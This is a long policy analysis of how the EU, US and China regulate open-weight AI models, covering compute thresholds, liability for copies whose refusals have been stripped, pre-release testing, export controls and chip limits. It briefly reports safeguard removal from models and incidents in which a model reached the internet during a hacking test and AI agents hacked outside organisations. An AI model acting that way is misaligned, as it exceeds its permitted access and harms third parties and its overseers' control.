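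De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, says that "free and open-source" is ambiguous. If the term requires developers to release their training data, most Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models don't qualify. If it only requires open weights, risky models might escape scrutiny. The Commission has settled part of this, since its conditions don't include releasing the training data. The ambiguity also matters less than De Gregorio suggests, because a developer whose model doesn't qualify only has to complete the ordinary paperwork.

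The heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, whether open or closed. The Commission justifies the exemption for open models by saying that they support research and are already transparent. That is a fair reason to waive some paperwork. But letting anyone inspect a model does not ensure that somebody has tested whether it could help people make a biological weapon, which would also harm people who never used the model.

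### The threshold for systemic risk

The Commission presumes that a model is among the most capable, and so carries systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. The Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, left this threshold and the open-source exemption unchanged, as its official text on EUR-Lex shows.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is over the threshold.

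Many recent open-weight models save computing power by using only some of their parameters for each token. A model with a trillion parameters that used 40 billion for each token could train on 30 trillion tokens with 7.2 × 10^24 operations. A very capable open-weight model might therefore stay below the threshold and, with the right licence, its provider would need little more than a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

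The Commission can correct for this by designating a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. De Gregorio likewise wants officials to adjust for what a model can do, because a compute threshold can catch harmless models and miss efficient, dangerous ones. But designating an open-weight model after its release is too late to keep the weights private.

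A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is less capable than the leading ones, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The notice could arrive during training, which would give officials much longer than the four days between the government tests of Kimi K3 and the planned release of its weights. However, the developer does not need the Commission's permission to release the model.

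### Who is responsible for a stripped copy

Suppose someone in the EU downloads an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, removes its refusals and publishes the result. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The threshold here is 10^25 operations.

Vonk estimated the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, that sum buys 600 hours and about 8.6 × 10^20 operations, or roughly 0.003 per cent of the original training compute. The modifier would have to spend more than 11,000 times as much to cross the threshold.

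The original developer is still responsible for its own model. Before release, it had to assess and reduce the systemic risks, and a serious assessment would cover the removal of the model's refusals, as OpenAI's did for gpt-oss. But the developer does not become the provider of the modified copy, and cannot correct or recall it. A company that builds a chatbot on the copy has duties for the chatbot. The person in Lyon has no duties as a model provider, and neither does anyone who downloads the copy for private use.

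The guidelines may leave a way around this result. According to the text quoted by PYMNTS, a news site, a modifier becomes a provider if the change makes a significant difference to the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". Removing the refusals from a model that can attack company networks might well increase its systemic risk while using almost no compute. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) says the Commission will judge significance case by case, and *EU Commission* (Orrick, 2025) describes the one-third figure as only an "indicative criterion".

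The FAQ is less flexible and says that modifiers become providers only when they pass the one-third threshold. Neither document binds the courts, so the AI Office could try to treat the person in Lyon as a provider, but that would contradict its own published advice. It would also gain little, because the Commission limits a modifier's duties to documenting the changes and any new training data, which would not make the copy any safer.

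The Commission set a high compute threshold for modifications to protect ordinary businesses. Many European companies adapt existing models, and a spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that small modifications should not bring undue burdens. That is sensible for a firm training a model on its product catalogue. But the amount of compute used to modify a model is a poor indicator of how dangerous the result is.

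A narrower rule could apply to anyone who deliberately removes the safeguards from a systemic-risk model and publishes the result, regardless of how much compute they used. The rule would have to depend on intent, because innocent fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards. Publishers could hide that intent by renaming the file, and tracing a copy's origin is technically difficult.

### The new ban on sexual deepfake systems

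The Digital Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes.

The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as systems that foreseeably produce such images "without requiring significant technical modification" and lack reasonable safeguards. The second category could include some of the image editors on Hugging Face that undressed people even when users made no attempt to bypass a safeguard. It is less clear whether the ban applies when a user adds a LoRA file to an ordinary image model, because the file may not count as an AI system by itself and courts have yet to decide whether adding one is a significant modification.

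In April, while lawmakers were still debating the text, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) warned that a ban could go too far against open-source developers, and argued that developers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable when others misuse their systems. The final text partly addresses this concern by requiring only corrective measures that are reasonable given how the developer released the system, and it mentions open-source releases as an example. A developer of an open image model will therefore have to do more before release, but probably will not have to take measures that are impossible afterwards.

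The ban also applies to people who use any system to make such images. But the Act exempts purely personal use, so a man who makes fake nudes of a colleague at home would probably fall under criminal law instead.

### The Code of Practice and developers outside Europe

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice or by other means. Özcan and colleagues explain that the Code includes core safety measures that both open and closed developers should take before release. Because open-weight developers will struggle to monitor misuse after release, the Code puts more emphasis on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model.

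De Gregorio points out that some measures in a draft of the Code, such as protecting the weights from theft, achieve nothing once the weights are public. The emphasis on measures taken before release is therefore right.

The signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Mistral and OpenAI have published open weights. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. A developer that refuses still has the same legal duties, but it has to persuade the Commission that its own methods of meeting them are adequate.

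The same duties apply to Chinese developers. Offering a model for download in the EU counts as putting it on the market, and De Gregorio gives publication on Hugging Face as an example. A Chinese developer of a systemic-risk model must therefore notify the Commission, test the model and appoint a representative in the EU.

A developer can avoid this by excluding EU use in its licence. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a European company that builds the model into a product anyway becomes the model's provider. It could then have to document training it had no part in. The exclusion would do little to stop private users in Europe, who can download the same file.

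Fines are also a weaker threat to a developer with few European customers or assets. Moonshot and Z.ai have some reason to stay on good terms with the Commission because they sell access to their models. A developer that only gave its weights away would have much less reason to do so.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026) describes rules, adopted in July, for the unit's access to models through programming interfaces. Open-weight models are easier for the unit to access because staff can download the weights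 without requesting access.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 the next day. Whether Z.ai received a request is unknown. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission did not name the recipients and did not write to every developer.

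Public attention then turned to closed models. In September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

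OpenAI could recall a model by switching off its service, but a recall of GLM-5.3 would not reach private copies. The Commission has not yet publicly used its powers on an open-weight release, so we don't know what it would do about a developer that published a dangerous model after weak testing.

The new enforcement powers have helped outside critics less than they could have. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three reporting tools. Anyone can complain about AI systems that the AI Office supervises, people who work with a provider can report it confidentially, and companies that build on a model can report its developer. None is clearly meant for an academic who downloads an open-weight model and finds a dangerous flaw. That academic can still write to the AI Office or publish the results, but a formal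 route for such reports would make better use of the scrutiny that open weights allow.

### Too heavy or too light

De Gregorio argues that duties to monitor or control a model favour closed models because they fall hardest on open-weight developers, who cannot see what users do. This is a reasonable objection to any rule that holds a developer responsible for every later use, but it is less persuasive against the Act's actual duties. A qualifying open-source developer below the systemic-risk threshold has only two main documents to produce. Developers above the threshold need money and specialist staff for testing, but they also need both to train a model on that scale.

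Özcan and colleagues have the opposite concern, that closed models could face rigorous scrutiny while equally capable open ones get very little. The Act sets the same duties for open and closed models with systemic risk, so this two-tier system would come mainly from how the AI Office uses its time. The law itself, however, leaves a gap after release. It can improve a known developer's testing and hold a business to account for its product, but it barely reaches the careless or malicious private users at the centre of the case against wide release.

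If a developer tests its model badly, hardly anyone later in the supply chain has both the duty and the ability to correct the problem. The decision to release therefore matters much more than anything the Act requires afterwards.

### Release in tiers

Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, want developers to open a model only as far as they can show is safe. Most models could still be fully open, and existing ones would not have to be withdrawn. A model above a risk threshold might be shared only with approved researchers, as some medical databases are, or kept in a controlled environment where people can work with it but cannot copy the weights. Some future models might never be safe enough to open even partly.

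National AI safety institutes would lead work on risk thresholds and test methods. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* adds that governments should use public purchasing to support European open-weight developers, since relying on Chinese models would replace one dependency with another. It also suggests guarding the specialist data that people need to adapt a model for dangerous work, which may be easier than controlling the model itself.

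The proposal concentrates on the period before release, when the Act is strongest, and does not affect small models. It would also have given testers more than eleven days with GLM-5.3.

The tier for approved researchers is the weakest part. A leaked medical database is a serious breach of privacy, but a single leaked copy of a model's weights turns restricted release into open release. This happened in 2023, when Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers and somebody posted the weights online about a week later. A controlled environment is safer for the most capable models.

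The thresholds also don't exist yet, and a European rule would not stop a developer elsewhere from publishing an equally capable model. Because the capability lag is short, holding back one company's weights might delay wide access by only a few months. The delay would be longer if American and Chinese developers followed the same tiers, but the EU can set conditions only for its own market and would need the American and Chinese governments to cooperate.

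## The United States: from monitoring to a dispute over restrictions

The United States could do more to control open-weight models than the European Union can, because Hugging Face, Nvidia and the largest cloud companies are all American. For years the federal government mostly monitored them. In 2026 it set up a pre-release review of new models, but the review reportedly excludes open-weight ones.

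### The 2024 advice to monitor

In October 2023 President Biden told the Commerce Department to study powerful models whose weights anyone can download. One of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), collected 332 public comments and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) the following July. NTIA concluded that the evidence was not strong enough to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones.

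NTIA recommended monitoring open models rather than restricting them immediately. Officials would track how long open models took to match closed ones, set thresholds for concern, and consider limiting access if the risk rose. NTIA recognised that, under this plan, the evidence for a restriction might appear only after somebody had developed or released a model with a dangerous ability.

CAISI, also part of the Commerce Department, now does some of this monitoring. It published its assessment of GLM-5.3, for example, on 17 September 2026, 23 days after Z.ai released the weights. By then, even an alarming result could have led only to limits on further distribution.

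President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That July his administration's AI Action Plan encouraged American developers to release open-weight models.

### State laws and modified copies

California's legislature tried to settle who is responsible for a modified copy of a model. SB 1047, which it passed in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties, from the model and its derivatives, including copies that others had fine-tuned for less than $10 million. Developers would also have had to be able to shut down a model, but only the copies under their control.

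The EU's rules appear to leave nobody with a model provider's duties for a copy whose safeguards have been removed. Under SB 1047, the original developer could have been liable if it had not taken reasonable care to guard against that removal. This would have given developers a strong reason to run tests like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. It might also have led some careful developers to stop publishing weights, while careless ones abroad continued.

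Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, leaving unsettled who should be responsible for copies of a model. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether people used a model in high-risk settings.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, does not address that question. It covers open-weight models because its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to copy or modify. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on it at release. If the developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, it must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to resemble SB 53, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law requires a model to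 pass a test before release or makes the developer responsible for copies whose safeguards have been removed.

The threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the EU's. Models that use only some of their parameters for each token can stay well below it, so some capable open-weight models could fall outside both state laws. Congress might also override these laws. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a bipartisan draft from June 2026 would temporarily preempt certain state AI laws.

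### A federal review that leaves out open models

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most advanced models before release. He was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and others in the technology industry (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The order does not require anyone to obtain a licence or permit.

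Developers who take part give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reports that the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and other agencies 60 days to design the system. The assessments are classified. Wilson Sonsini points out that developers receive the results only "as appropriate", and that the order does not define the standard for which models it covers.

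The White House showed the finished framework to large technology companies on 4 August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the framework who said it would not apply to open-weight models. Xinhua, summarising American news reports, said the framework covered closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, and that open-weight models could face review later if their abilities increased sharply.

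The evidence for the exemption therefore comes from anonymous accounts from early August. The White House had not published the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 ten days after the August meeting. It is not publicly known whether officials considered that model a large enough advance to change the framework's scope.

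More than 25 organisations from the left and right have asked the White House to publish the text. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. Those developers may have little reason to complain while they are exempt, but they cannot prepare for rules they have not seen.

The exemption could also reward developers for publishing weights. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a hacking test, a mistake by the testing company let the model onto the internet, where it altered another firm's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, about four weeks after it began selling access to the model. It was planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2.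 If the reports about the review are right, publishing those weights would exempt the newer model, even though Meta could no longer withdraw it if something went wrong.

### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

After Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, reports suggested that some officials wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies responded with an open letter dated 24 July, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter had 32 signatories according to early coverage, and about 270 by 27 August.

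The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They also say that a few closed models would be single points of failure, since such models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions". The letter does not mention China.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July that his company had never called for a ban on open-weight models. He described those without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop attackers, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and for tighter controls on chips and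 on distillation (training one model on another's answers).

Both sides therefore reject a ban and want targeted rules against improper distillation. They disagree mainly about what to assume before there is evidence of harm. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release to show whether a model is too dangerous. Amodei has the better argument about the most capable open-weight models, because a developer can fix a closed model after a harm is demonstrated, but an open-weight developer that waits that long can only make its next model safer.

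He also doubts that wide access generally helps defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years. The letter's examples come from software, where a fix can spread in days. Wide access may favor defenders when software updates itself but not when the threat is a pandemic virus, and the letter discusses openness too generally to draw that distinction.

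Both sides have money at stake. Among the signatories, Nvidia and AMD sell chips to people who run open-weight models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out servers. Hugging Face, Ollama and Venice, which sells access to stripped models, also signed. Google and OpenAI, which earn far more from closed models, did not sign at first but did so within days, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

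Anthropic did not sign, and Sacks was among those who accused it of using safety to defend its business. Amodei conceded that a ban would protect American companies from competition. Two measures he supports, limits on chips and on distillation, would do the same to a lesser degree, because they would hold back the Chinese developers that undercut Anthropic on price. His third measure, mandatory testing, would also apply to Anthropic.

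### Five options compared

| Option | Deployers it reaches | Deployers it misses | Cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal testing before release | Everyone who would run the tested model | Users of models whose developers refuse the test | Later releases, and some models withheld |
| Barring failed models from platforms and clouds | Most companies and casual users in the US | People with private copies or foreign servers | Loss of models they already rely on |
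| Export controls on weights | Foreign users, before publication | Users at home, and anyone who already has a copy | Identity checks in place of free downloads |
| Limits on chips and distillation | None directly; they slow the developers | Anyone running an existing model | Slower progress in cheap models |
| Public support for safer American models | Those who choose the new models | Those who prefer stripped or foreign ones | Little, apart from taxes |

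### The same tests for open and closed models

Of these options, only equal testing could prevent a dangerous American release. To the usual objection that testing is pointless when anyone can remove the safeguards, MacCarthy replies that people can also weaken closed models by fine-tuning, and that the possibility of removal is no excuse for omitting safeguards. This only partly answers the objection, because a closed developer can suspend the customer who did the fine-tuning. A better answer is to test the version an attacker would make, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

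Even if open and closed models faced the same tests, the same result could lead to different decisions. If a closed model is good at planning cyberattacks, its developer can add filters, check customers' identities and release it anyway. An open-weight developer has no comparable options, and may have to train the ability out or withhold the weights. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules which penalise open models would favour closed companies and leave the market for open models to other countries. That is a real drawback, but treating the two kinds of release identically would ignore the main difference in risk between them. Amodei's proposal would limit the drawback by exempting less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities.

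Testing need not take long. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former State Department official, says that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. It estimates that regular testing, including of Chinese models, would cost $60 million a year. This is far less than the cost of training one leading model.

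The United States cannot force a Chinese developer to submit a model for testing before release. It could make testing a condition of selling in the American market, as MacCarthy suggests, but this would have little effect on a developer that only gave its weights away.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would make some checks compulsory for American developers. Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, introduced it on 23 July with support from the Democrat Lori Trahan. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill provides for independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size. A small company can also publish a dangerous model, though size is a reasonable guide to what a company can afford. The bill will lapse if it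 has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

### Barring models that fail

A test achieves little if a model that fails it stays available, so MacCarthy wants the government to ban models that fail and to enforce the ban through hosting platforms and cloud companies. He accepts that some people would still obtain banned models, but argues that the same is true of guns and child abuse imagery, which governments ban anyway.

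Guns are a weak comparison because, unlike model weights, they cannot be copied for free. Child abuse imagery is a closer one. Bans have not stopped people from sharing it, but they have pushed it off mainstream sites, where casual users might otherwise come across it. Civitai's ban on models of real people also made those models harder to find there, though many soon reappeared on Hugging Face. A federal ban would cover both sites but not direct sharing between users. NTIA notes that Mistral first published its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, which has no central site to close.

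Size matters more than it did for image models. Few people can run a model as large as Kimi K3 without renting servers, so a rule for cloud companies would affect most of its potential users in the United States. The rule would hardly affect anyone who already had a stripped model that fits on a laptop. The rule's reach matches the danger fairly well, because the largest open-weight models are generally also the most capable.

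Amodei objects that bad actors are not legitimate American businesses. His objection applies to a ban on businesses using these models, but less well to a ban on hosting them, since criminals and spies use American services too. APT28's malware, for example, sent its requests to a Qwen model through Hugging Face. But a state-backed group that lost access to this service could run the same model on its own servers.

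The government already has legal powers it might use. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes a Commerce Department programme that can bar American companies from using technology supplied by foreign adversaries. The department used it against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024 and against a whole category of Chinese car technology in 2025. But the programme covers only foreign suppliers, so it could not stop an American developer from publishing an equally dangerous model.

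Many of that article's complaints about Chinese models would also apply if the models were closed. CAISI has found that they repeat Communist Party positions and are easier to hijack with hidden instructions, which are good reasons for a defence contractor to avoid them. But a ban based on such findings could remove a model that poses little risk of misuse.

A ban would hurt lawful users in ways beyond price. Brookings points out that open-weight models can run inside a vehicle or a rescue drone, where the delay in contacting a distant server is unacceptable, and can keep working when the connection fails. If the government had barred GLM-5.2 when it came out, Hugging Face's investigators might not have had the model they used in July. A ban limited to models that failed published tests, with exceptions for vetted defenders, would avoid some of this damage.

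### Export controls at particular points

An export control can work quickly on a closed model, as the government showed in June. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Fable 5 was back in service by July, when Hugging Face's investigators tried it.

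No letter could have had this effect on a model that people had already downloaded. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. For an American developer, the obvious one is the moment before publication, when the weights are still on its servers. After that, officials can control only what people need to build or run a model, such as chips and rented computing power.

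Controlling publication would be a large change, because American export rules generally do not cover information that anyone can freely obtain. A January 2025 rule restricted the weights of some closed models but exempted published weights, and a few months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Developers could therefore avoid a control on weights by publishing them, much as they can reportedly avoid the 2026 review.

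If the government closed this gap, developers would have to check who downloads their models. Another article for Just Security argues that such checks would destroy the core of open access and do little to prevent misuse at home. Both criticisms are fair. A nationality check would stop a foreign student but not an American criminal. Chinese developers could also still publish their models, and foreign users could switch to those. The controls make most sense for the rare American model that is far ahead of every open alternative, but developers have so far tended to keep such models closed for commercial reasons.

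### Limits on chips and distillation

Chip controls act earlier, on the developer. Amodei argues that China makes too few advanced chips to build models more powerful than America's without American hardware. His main worry is an authoritarian government with the strongest AI, and he says that whether the weights are open is irrelevant to that concern. But he also expects the controls to reduce misuse by making it harder to train models that are outside American jurisdiction.

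Restrictions that delay a model's release affect all deployers alike. If a Chinese developer releases a model six months later than planned, hospitals and ransomware gangs both have to wait. The delay is useful if defenders use it to fix weaknesses in their systems, but it also slows progress in the models that many lawful users can afford.

The controls have had limited success. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that they limit Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that DeepSeek still produced highly competitive open-weight models through more efficient methods. By AISI's estimates, the lag in hacking ability did not widen between 2025 and July 2026, while the controls were in force. The controls may still have had an effect, since the lag might have been even shorter without them. An article for Just Security similarly concludes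 that export controls may gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI.

Some of the chips get through. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said Moonshot obtained advanced chips directly and through data centres in Thailand. Bills before Congress, including the Chip Security Act, would tighten enforcement. More inspectors can reduce smuggling, but they can't stop developers from using better training methods.

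Kratsios also said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch, so it partly makes up for a shortage of chips. Fable 5 became available in June and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July, so Fable 5 could have contributed only to the last weeks of training. Those weeks could still matter, since Z.ai more than doubled its ExploitBench score by further training the same base model.

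The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that distil American models without permission. It is hard to stop them without hindering lawful work. Researchers and start-ups routinely use one model's answers to train or evaluate another, as the July letter points out. A developer of closed models that watches for industrial-scale copying will probably look for unusually large volumes of requests, and some of those will come from legitimate customers. Sanctions on named companies would not affect those customers, but they require good evidence of who sent the requests.

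### Paying for safer American models

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes that the government compete with Chinese open-weight models instead of restricting them. It would promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set standards of performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. Federal agencies that need to run or adapt their own models would give preference to secure American ones. Hedlin also proposes that closed developers consider selling American open-weight companies the right to distil their best models.

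This would appeal to companies that now choose Chinese models because they are cheap and adaptable. Unlike any of the restrictions, it would give them an alternative without taking anything away. Hedlin also hopes American researchers would develop safeguards that are hard to remove and share them with other countries, including China, as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

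The plan does much less about people who want a model without safeguards. They could keep using existing models whose safeguards have been removed, or try to remove the new model's. The plan's value for safety depends on safeguards that resist removal, and methods for making them do not yet work reliably, least of all against misuse for hacking.

Distillation rights could even make matters worse by helping American open-weight developers catch up with the best closed models, which would shorten the time defenders have to prepare. A subsidy would also give developers a financial reason to publish models they might otherwise have kept closed. The government could reduce both risks by paying only for models that pass worst-case tests run by someone other than the developer and that lack strong hacking or biological abilities. It would then be paying for useful models somewhat behind the frontier,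 which are what most businesses need.

Hedlin's other argument is diplomatic. If Washington proposed safety standards for frontier open-weight models without having any such models of its own, Beijing could reasonably suspect it of trying to hobble Chinese companies. If both countries had comparable models, each government would be accepting limits on its own developers. MacCarthy also wants cooperation with China, but thinks the United States gives away leverage by exempting open models from its review. Their proposals are compatible, since the government could pay for American open-weight models and still require them to pass the same tests as everyone else's.

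## China's draft export controls on AI models

The Chinese government can make Moonshot or Z.ai submit a model for testing or keep its weights private, which the American government cannot do. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so Chinese rules could affect the world's supply before any weights are downloaded. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some large models. Companies would need a licence to publish the weights of those models, but the government would grant it automatically.

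### Openness and control in Xi's speech

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees with some observers who concluded from this that China would keep releasing weights whatever the risk. Xi next asked for greater awareness of risk and for AI that stays secure and controllable, and he ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about open source also dates from a 2017 government plan, which predates today's language models.

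Webster thinks Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two aims. It could have stopped the release of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so officials presumably considered the risk acceptable. China benefited greatly from open models, which put Chinese technology into products around the world and undercut expensive American services. Chinese companies are also short of chips, so they struggle to serve many users while training the next model. Publishing the weights lets others do some of the serving. BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, reports that many Chinese developers keep their models open to gain users.

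Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead Chinese officials to end open release. Anyone who wants to reach a large audience in China has to use platforms that check identities and monitor posts, whichever model people use to write them. He thinks a threat to China's own computer systems is more likely to change officials' minds. In August he cited British and American tests that put Chinese models well behind in hacking. GLM-5.3 later closed much of that gap, and Z.ai still published its weights.

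By that time officials had been discussing controls for more than two months. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks from June, with options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry was consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai's Chinese name) in July. The talks began before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, so the model's release did not prompt them, though it may have added urgency.

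### Which models the draft covers

China has long kept a catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains that companies may not export prohibited technologies, need a licence for restricted ones, and can export anything else freely as long as they register the contract. The October announcement from 商务部 (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce, proposes 40 additions: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine.

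Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, summarises an explanation of the AI rules by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. China would ban the export of models trained on its "core data", a legal category for the data it considers most important to national security. It would restrict models trained on the less sensitive "important data", whatever their size. Other large models would come under the rules if they

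- took more than 10^26 operations to train,
- have more than two trillion parameters, or
- rank among the ten most capable in the world.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion, according to 东方财富网's *模型参数越来越大 国产算力如何适配？* (2026). Models of this size would be covered by the parameter limit, but they might not reach the threshold for computing power. If a model with 2.4 trillion parameters used only 50 billion for each token, then by the usual rule of thumb it would have to train on more than 330 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. The parameter limit therefore covers models that the California and New York laws, whose thresholds are based only on operations, might not cover.

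The top-ten rule could cover a smaller model that performs unusually well. But rankings depend on the choice of tests, and a model can drop out of the top ten because rivals improve, without becoming any less dangerous.

Two other entries concern hacking. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) lists a ban on technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and a restriction on technology that uses AI to help find software flaws. If officials apply these entries to general models such as GLM-5.3, Z.ai might need a licence to export its next model, or might not be able to export it at all. If they apply them only to specialised tools, a general model with the same abilities could avoid both entries.

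Exporters have to judge for themselves whether the interim registration rules cover their technology, according to the commerce ministry's answers to reporters, reprinted in 金融界's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). A company that wants to publish its model weights has a reason to read the hacking entries narrowly.

### Online access, foreign servers and published weights

The ministry says that what counts as an export depends mainly on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A foreigner who uses a Chinese model through a website never receives the model itself, so the ministry doesn't count this as an export. The table shows how the ministry would treat a restricted model and who could watch its use in each case.

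| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft | Who could monitor use |
|---|---|---|
| Programming interface, app or website | Not an export of the model | The developer |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Not an export of the model | Nobody by default |
| The developer's own cloud abroad | Export; automatic licence available | The developer |
| A customer's servers abroad | Export; licence needed | The customer |
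| Publication of the weights | Export; automatic licence | Nobody, for private copies |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls | Nobody, for private copies |

An export control restricts who can receive a model but doesn't oversee what they do with it. If a bank in Singapore wanted to run a restricted Chinese model on its own servers, the ministry would learn the bank's name and could refuse the licence, but it would not see what the bank's staff asked the model to do. If the developer published the weights instead, anyone, including the bank or a criminal, could download them without applying for a licence.

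The draft is therefore strictest about transfers to a known customer and most lenient about transfers to everybody. Anyone mainly worried about careless or malicious deployers would do the opposite. An automatic licence also doesn't help identify such deployers, since the developer doesn't know who will download the model.

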